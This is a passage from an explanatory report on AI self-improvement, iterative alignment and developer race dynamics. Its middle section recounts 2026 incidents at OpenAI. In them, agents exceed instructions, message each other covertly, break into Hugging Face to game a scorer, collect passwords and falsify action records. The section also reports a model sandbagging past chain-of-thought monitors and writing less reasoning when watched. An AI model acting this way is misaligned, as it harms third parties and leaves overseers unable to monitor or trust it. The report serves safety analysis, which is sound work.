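Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. The denominator, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the numerator, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once, and α accounts for extra thinking being worth less when the computing power for experiments stays the same.

This is the same threshold as in Ord's first equation. The model's exponent in that equation is 1 + λα − β, which is above 1 exactly when λα is larger than β. If β is 0.5 and λα is 0.6, the ratio λα/β is 1.2 and each doubling of software quality takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λα is 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time.

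Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the ratio is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They also estimate that replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast would initially make software progress eight times faster, again as a median. Overall, they see about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The acceleration would end as software approached its limits, which they place between a millionfold and a ten-quadrillionfold improvement in efficiency.

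Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have done or to make sure the systems are safe. Their figures therefore describe how fast capability might grow without step-by-step control, and a developer that kept such control would go more slowly.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

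In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether acceleration is currently self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power from outside. This requires the product of three quantities to be above 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
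2. The second quantity is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. The third is how much better algorithms add to capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

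To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

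They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. But their conclusion also depends on the threshold, which is as uncertain as the estimate. In one of the studies they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% gain per point would be enough to make the feedback self-sustaining. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

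Two researchers who worked on the paper describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft in a piece for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has also been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Ord points out that a measurement above or below the threshold today can't settle how the process ends, because the strength of the feedback may change as capability grows.

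### What the measurements of capability show

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least informative about the strongest models.

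Ord sees a deeper limit to what time horizons measure. A system's time horizon could go to infinity if it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still couldn't learn on the job or needed far more examples than a person does. He also notes that the choice of scale can make the same progress look steady or explosive. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

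Measures of how much research AI does are closer to the inputs the models require. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. The two findings are consistent, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

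Other figures show a similar gap between activity and progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, twice the productivity gain that staff estimated for themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without human help.

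### What is known about the alignment side

All these models track capability. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, but he doesn't model the difference.

The figures on resources are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Neither these estimates nor Anthropic's 26% figure separates alignment research from other work.

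The clearest figure on funding and computing power for alignment research is the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered. The best evidence on automation is Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers, which covered mainly experimental work. This evidence doesn't track the growth of alignment research over time in a way that can be compared with capability growth, so it can't show whether alignment is keeping up.

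Companies could supply some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish research spending by type of input, such as staff, experiments and running AI agents. If companies also split each figure between capability and alignment, outsiders could compare how fast the two are growing.

### How the slowest part sets the pace

Without those figures, an invented example can at least show what the comparison depends on. If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

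speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose that building the next generation of AI and aligning it would each take people 100 weeks, and that AI works 20 times as fast as people on the tasks it can do.

| | Share done by AI | Time for people's part | Time for AI's part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 95% | 5 weeks | 4.75 weeks | 9.75 weeks | About 10 times |
| Alignment research | 80% | 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 24 weeks | About 4 times |

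The new system is ready after about 10 weeks, but developing the means to align it takes 24 weeks. A developer that waits for them can advance only as fast as its alignment research. Faster AI makes this mismatch worse. If AI worked 200 times as fast as people, capability research would go about 18 times as fast as it did without AI, but alignment research only 4.9 times as fast. However fast AI becomes, it can't speed up alignment research more than fivefold until it automates some of the 20% of the work that people still do.

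The two shares are assumptions, but there are reasons to expect them to differ in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when researchers make a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as with a new model architecture. They consider a "narrow" acceleration plausible, in which AI rapidly improves at software, mathematics and other checkable work while its broader abilities lag. Alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, so it would gain less from such an acceleration.

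The difference could also be small, or alignment research could grow faster. Plenty of alignment work is easy to check, such as fixing a fault that a benchmark measures, and some capability work depends on what researchers call taste. Capability research may also have to wait for large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Some alignment experiments need less computing power, such as those on weak-to-strong training, which used small models.

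More computing power would help alignment research, but how much depends on what makes up the slow 20%. If that part is mostly waiting for experiments to run, four times the computing power could cut those 20 weeks to 5. Alignment research would then take 9 weeks in total and finish just before capability research.

If human judgement is the slow part of alignment research, more computing power alone isn't enough for it to keep pace with capability research. Suppose the developer moves some computing power from capability to alignment, so that AI works 40 times as fast as people on alignment but only 10 times as fast on capability. Alignment still takes 22 weeks, against 14.5 for capability. If the developer also doubles the number of people working on alignment, and they can divide the work, alignment takes 12 weeks.

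### Doubts that an explosion will occur

Many sceptics expect this kind of bottleneck to hold back capability research itself. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an AI system whose efficiency depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making one 100 times cheaper cuts the total by just under half, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. They call the result a growth spurt. Some improvements also have little room to continue. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

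Computing power may be the most important bottleneck, because AI can propose more experiments than a company has the chips to run. Past progress may also have depended on increasingly large training runs. In a 2025 study discussed by Cunningham's team, Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would not help until a developer had more computing power.

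Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected ever more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that use it more efficiently. It may also keep growing, since more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. That feedback loop is slower than one in software, and shortages of electricity or capital, or public opposition, could hold it back. Local opponents helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

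The other main objection is that ideas get harder to find. Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accepts this but argues that progress can still speed up in calendar time. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and build on shared results, and progress accelerates whenever such changes outweigh the extra effort each improvement needs. AI could have the same effect by adding researchers.

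Davidson and Houlden's ratio already accounts for falling returns, through β. Sceptics and supporters therefore need evidence on whether falling returns outweigh the added labour, and neither side has much. A summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the case for a ratio above 1 as suggestive, but based on weak data and badly specified models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but less so if AI did the work instead of people.

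Forecasts also differ widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't dismiss the possibility.

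How a bottleneck affects iterative alignment depends on which work it slows. A shortage of chips for large training runs would delay new generations of models while researchers continued to study the current one. A shortage of people who can judge research would slow alignment most, and capability could then advance faster than alignment even without an intelligence explosion.

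## OpenAI in 2026, when a stronger model was harder to monitor

Several times in 2026, OpenAI's systems outpaced its ability to check them. Each time, OpenAI found a fault, stopped some of its work, made changes and carried on. These episodes are the nearest thing to a real trial of iterative alignment, and they show how a developer responds to this problem, which models of growth can't.

### An early repair

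Before the larger troubles that summer, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a new model built to work alone for very long periods. It kept trying where earlier models gave up. OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, an office chat program. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model managed to do so after trying for an hour. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other participants had already copied the method into record-setting submissions.

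OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing access, writing new tests based on the failures, and training the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the bad sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. Several weeks after it restored access, it had seen no serious recurrence.

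OpenAI concluded that limited, monitored use reveals faults that tests miss. The blog thezvi welcomed the decision to take the model down but warned that a developer who patches one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked a break-in at another company to OpenAI's agents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline began leaving each other messages, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra.

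The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and security staff begin repairs that also erase the messages |
| 8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
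| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had known some of the facts for weeks, but the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

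OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors before running them on the old records.

### Why the agents attacked

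OpenAI also invited outside investigators, including Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days of work at the company, during which they saw more than a thousand transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

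Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, while a few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

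At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts. Their aim was to fool the scorer, and they did not mention fooling people. But people who review AI research rely on that record, which is less useful if the agent can change it.

The behaviour began in training. OpenAI found that, during a run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more often and were then rewarded for it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

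After they had stopped thinking about their own tasks, some agents collected passwords and access for the group to use. Hubinger had feared that training on long tasks might lead to power-seeking, though he had seen hardly any evidence of it by late 2025. The agents' behavior looks a little like that, but it is weaker than what he described because they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of longer-term goals.

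The harm from the breach happened while OpenAI was studying the model. The usual account of iterative alignment, in which people study generation N+1 and only then decide whether to deploy it, leaves out this risk.

### The August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did so because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

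During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. In the new monitoring, classifiers check a model's internal activity on every token it produces, much like the probes researchers have built to detect deception. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which study the model's actions and reasoning.

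OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. In July, OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the break-in. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### What a monitor learns from a chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually an AI model that reads another model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It may read the reasoning alone or the full record, including the monitored model's actions and their results.

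The reasoning is useful because the same action can have different motives. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding what it did. If the agent has just written that someone might notice the log, the monitor has evidence that it meant to hide something. Reasoning matters most for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which auditors have struggled to distinguish from inability.

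This only works while models write down what they are thinking. A model punished for what the monitor reads may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping it, as with other detectors. OpenAI therefore tries to keep the AI graders that score its models in training from seeing the chain of thought. But CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces OpenAI's announcement that graders had accidentally seen some of the reasoning of models it later released. OpenAI found no clear evidence of damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis.

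OpenAI's own researchers had argued in 2025 that this kind of monitoring was valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalls.

### Astra's better behaviour

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than Sol and harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. In another test, where the models met a warning or barrier they should have respected, Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI wrote the second test after Astra finished training, so Astra can't have trained on it.

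Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

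In a later report by the institute, Astra did worse than its predecessor, Sol. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in a real situation. However, the institute notes that other companies' models have caused real security incidents after wrongly saying they were in a simulation.

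### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI rates its monitors with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score 0.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and so did monitors that read the full record. The main cause is that Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding things. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra concealed them in a more obvious way.

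These were ordinary tests, in which nobody had encouraged Astra to hide anything. The "Safety overview" describes the findings as based largely on adversarial tests. That description fits the most alarming findings but leaves out this decline.

The next table compares abilities that would help a model to evade a monitor. The figures for mathematics come from the AI Security Institute.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
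|---|---|---|
| How often it obeys an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Time a person would need for mathematics problems that it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of its deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor catches when it has orders to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

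The last row comes from a test in which OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. It also told Astra to do badly on programming tasks and to avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's working monitoring system, which reads the full record, caught 2.1% of those cases. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

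Even without such an order, Astra sometimes revealed less in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks contained none. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught every attack.

Reassuringly, Astra doesn't seem able to disguise long reasoning as something else. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing other work, and chose problems that it could not solve without written reasoning. A monitor reading the full record detected this every time. The danger therefore lies mostly in misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

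Full monitoring therefore still works well against conspicuous attacks and poorly against sandbagging. This is a problem for iterative alignment, because a model could hold back on research into aligning its successor without doing anything conspicuous. Astra was instructed to sandbag in every case, so the tests show its capabilities rather than its tendencies.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. This control grew during reinforcement learning, as did Astra's ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The company is fairly confident that graders didn't cause it by scoring the reasoning, and quite confident that Astra's new design didn't either. That design, a "looped Transformer", runs text through some of the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies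 might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

### Why the release decision is hard to judge

OpenAI says it released Astra despite the weaker monitoring because Astra is better aligned. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from the same kind of monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the monitor had caught all of Sol's serious cases but only 47% of Astra's, the two models would have seriously misbehaved about equally often.

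There is no sign that the monitor missed that many, and the tests with a forbidden shortcut or a warning counted what the models did. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in many settings, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as models write less.

One important kind of monitoring worked less well on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI says in the system card that similar declines in future generations would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It is also looking for alternatives, including detectors that read a model's internal activity.

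### The second pause and the model OpenAI held back

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to incidents that summer in which the company's agents had probed American government websites.

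On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

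Requiring a safety case before training continues would address the gap that the July breach exposed, since a model can do damage long before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen behaviour. A safety case for training would also depend on monitoring results, so if monitors miss more with each generation, later safety cases would be weaker even though they would need to prove more.

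### Changes since October

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, so the containment test improves as the models do.

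If a monitor finds that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The test for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand.

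OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

OpenAI cites its second pause as a costly choice made for safety. It is unclear when full training resumed. Anthropic also delayed the early training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

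### Caught in time or found too late

OpenAI's 2026 can be read as a year in which the company found problems, fixed them and became more careful, or as one in which it learned of the worst problem only after its agents had harmed someone else.

| Problem | Who noticed it, and when | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model exceeded its limits | OpenAI, during limited internal use | No serious recurrence by 20 July |
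| Agents exchanged messages in training | An OpenAI team, about two weeks after the first message | Agents had a new message board by 8 July |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within five days | Another agent reached an outside service on 20 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
| GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI released it with more monitoring |

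The second reading is right about July. OpenAI had the evidence in May, didn't pass it to the people who needed it, and ran its riskiest tests without its monitors. With better organisation, OpenAI might have prevented the breach using the methods it already had.

The first reading better fits the events of the autumn. OpenAI stopped the September run itself and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, at some cost to its business. But the agent in September still reached the outside world after two months of work on containment, so the repairs had reduced the problem but not ended it.

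It is harder to say whether the repairs address the causes, because nobody outside OpenAI has checked. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week around the attack, and OpenAI's training and planned repairs were outside their scope. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would work reliably. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, while OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks.

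## The race between developers

A developer that stops for months to investigate a misbehaving model may fall behind a rival. Competition can therefore leave too little time to check each generation of models, even at a company that wants to do it properly. The strength of this pressure depends on how close the race is, how dangerous the developers think the next step is, and whether they can trust each other to wait.

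### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses these quantities.

- The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If µ is small, cutting corners does.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
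- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

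Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But it gives up 0.005, because its AI is 0.01 less likely to work in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same.

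The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, up from 20%, and each team has the same chance of winning as before. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, each team settles on a safety level of µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1.

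The next table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas. Each row changes one value from the first row.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

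More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Each of five equal teams has only a 20% chance of winning, so it seldom suffers from skipping a precaution, but overtaking the others is as tempting as before. More teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

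Lower enmity between teams always helps, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams.

Less obviously, knowing each other's capabilities can give teams more reason to drop precautions. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.7 and the runner-up's is 0.5, with enmity at 1. The runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would give up every precaution if that put it in front. The leader can stay level only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If neither team knew the gap, neither could tell whether dropping a precaution would change the result, so both would have less reason to drop one.

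Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. Which of the other two is safer can vary. When enmity and µ are low, it is safer for all teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own.

The percentages depend on invented values, so the useful results are the directions in which they move. The model also treats the race as a single decision by teams that know exactly how safe their AI is. Under iterative alignment, developers face that decision again with every generation of AI, and a developer that shortens its checks may not know how much safety it has given up.

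### Two developers and one button

Conitzer considers two developers who are each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1, gives the other no benefit, and does expected damage r to both.

He first assumes that the damage adds up, so each developer suffers 2r if both start. In the final row of the table, he assumes that a second explosion adds no further risk.

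| Game | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | ½ each | ¾ for the starter, −¼ for the other | 0 each |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −½ each | ¼ for the starter, −¾ for the other | 0 each |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 each | −½ for the starter, −1½ for the other | 0 each |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −½ each | −½ for the starter, −1½ for the other | 0 each |

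When risks add up, starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, where r is the risk, whatever the other developer does. If r is 1/4, both start and both are better off. If r is 3/4, each developer still gains 1/4 by starting, but when both start, each ends up 1/2 worse off than if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is 3/2, a developer that starts harms itself even if it has no rival.

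The two developers' risks might not add together if self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. At a risk of 3/2, a developer whose rival holds off should hold off too. But if the rival starts, the developer faces the whole danger anyway, so it may as well collect the benefit. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both start and one where neither does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

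Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, the whole house will burn down when either tenant lights candles. Neither would light them if living there alone, but if one tenant does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suggests they could end up in this position because they had always used tiny candles, until one day the shops sold only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to press ahead because pressing ahead used to be much less dangerous.

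He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about risk. The game can be a Stag Hunt without the extreme assumption. At a risk of 3/2, it has two equilibria as long as a second explosion adds less than two-thirds as much risk as the first.

### What each game calls for

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to wait isn't enough, because each developer does better by breaking it. Somebody has to change the payoffs so that each developer does better by waiting. With a risk of 3/4, a penalty larger than a quarter of the benefit would be enough, provided that whoever imposes it can detect a violation.

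Penalties are unnecessary in the Stag Hunt if each developer is confident that the other will wait. A developer that starts loses 1/2 for certain. One that waits loses nothing if its rival also waits and 3/2 if its rival starts, so it should wait if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. The required confidence is 1/r, which falls as the danger rises. When r is 10, a developer needs to be only 10% sure. An agreement with good inspection could provide this confidence even if it were not legally binding.

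If starting an intelligence explosion would harm a developer even when no rival starts one, knowing how large the risk is is enough to make the developer hold back, without a treaty or an inspector. If the risk is small compared with the benefit, developers have no reason to slow down.

Real developers may disagree about which game they are in. One that believes the risk is 1/4 will start regardless of what the others do. A second developer that puts the risk at 3/2 and thinks the developers' risks don't add together would then have a reason to start too. Evidence that changed the first developer's mind about the risk would help both.

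Conitzer points out that developers already use AI in much of their research and could slide into full AI self-improvement without ever deciding to start. If people defined a red line in advance, developers would face a clear decision about whether to cross it, and it would be easier to tell whether somebody had.

### How a developer spends its lead

In the 2013 model, when every team's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In practice, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend almost six months on alignment and still finish first.

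A developer can spend its lead only once, unless it rebuilds it. If every generation needs three extra weeks of checking, a six-month lead covers eight generations. Uncertainty about the length of the lead reduces the time the developer can safely spend. If the lead is equally likely to be any length between two and ten months, a developer that wants to be 90% sure of staying ahead can spend only 2.8 months.

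Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic. He thought the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally and work on the next one, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily give alignment research more time before the next generation.

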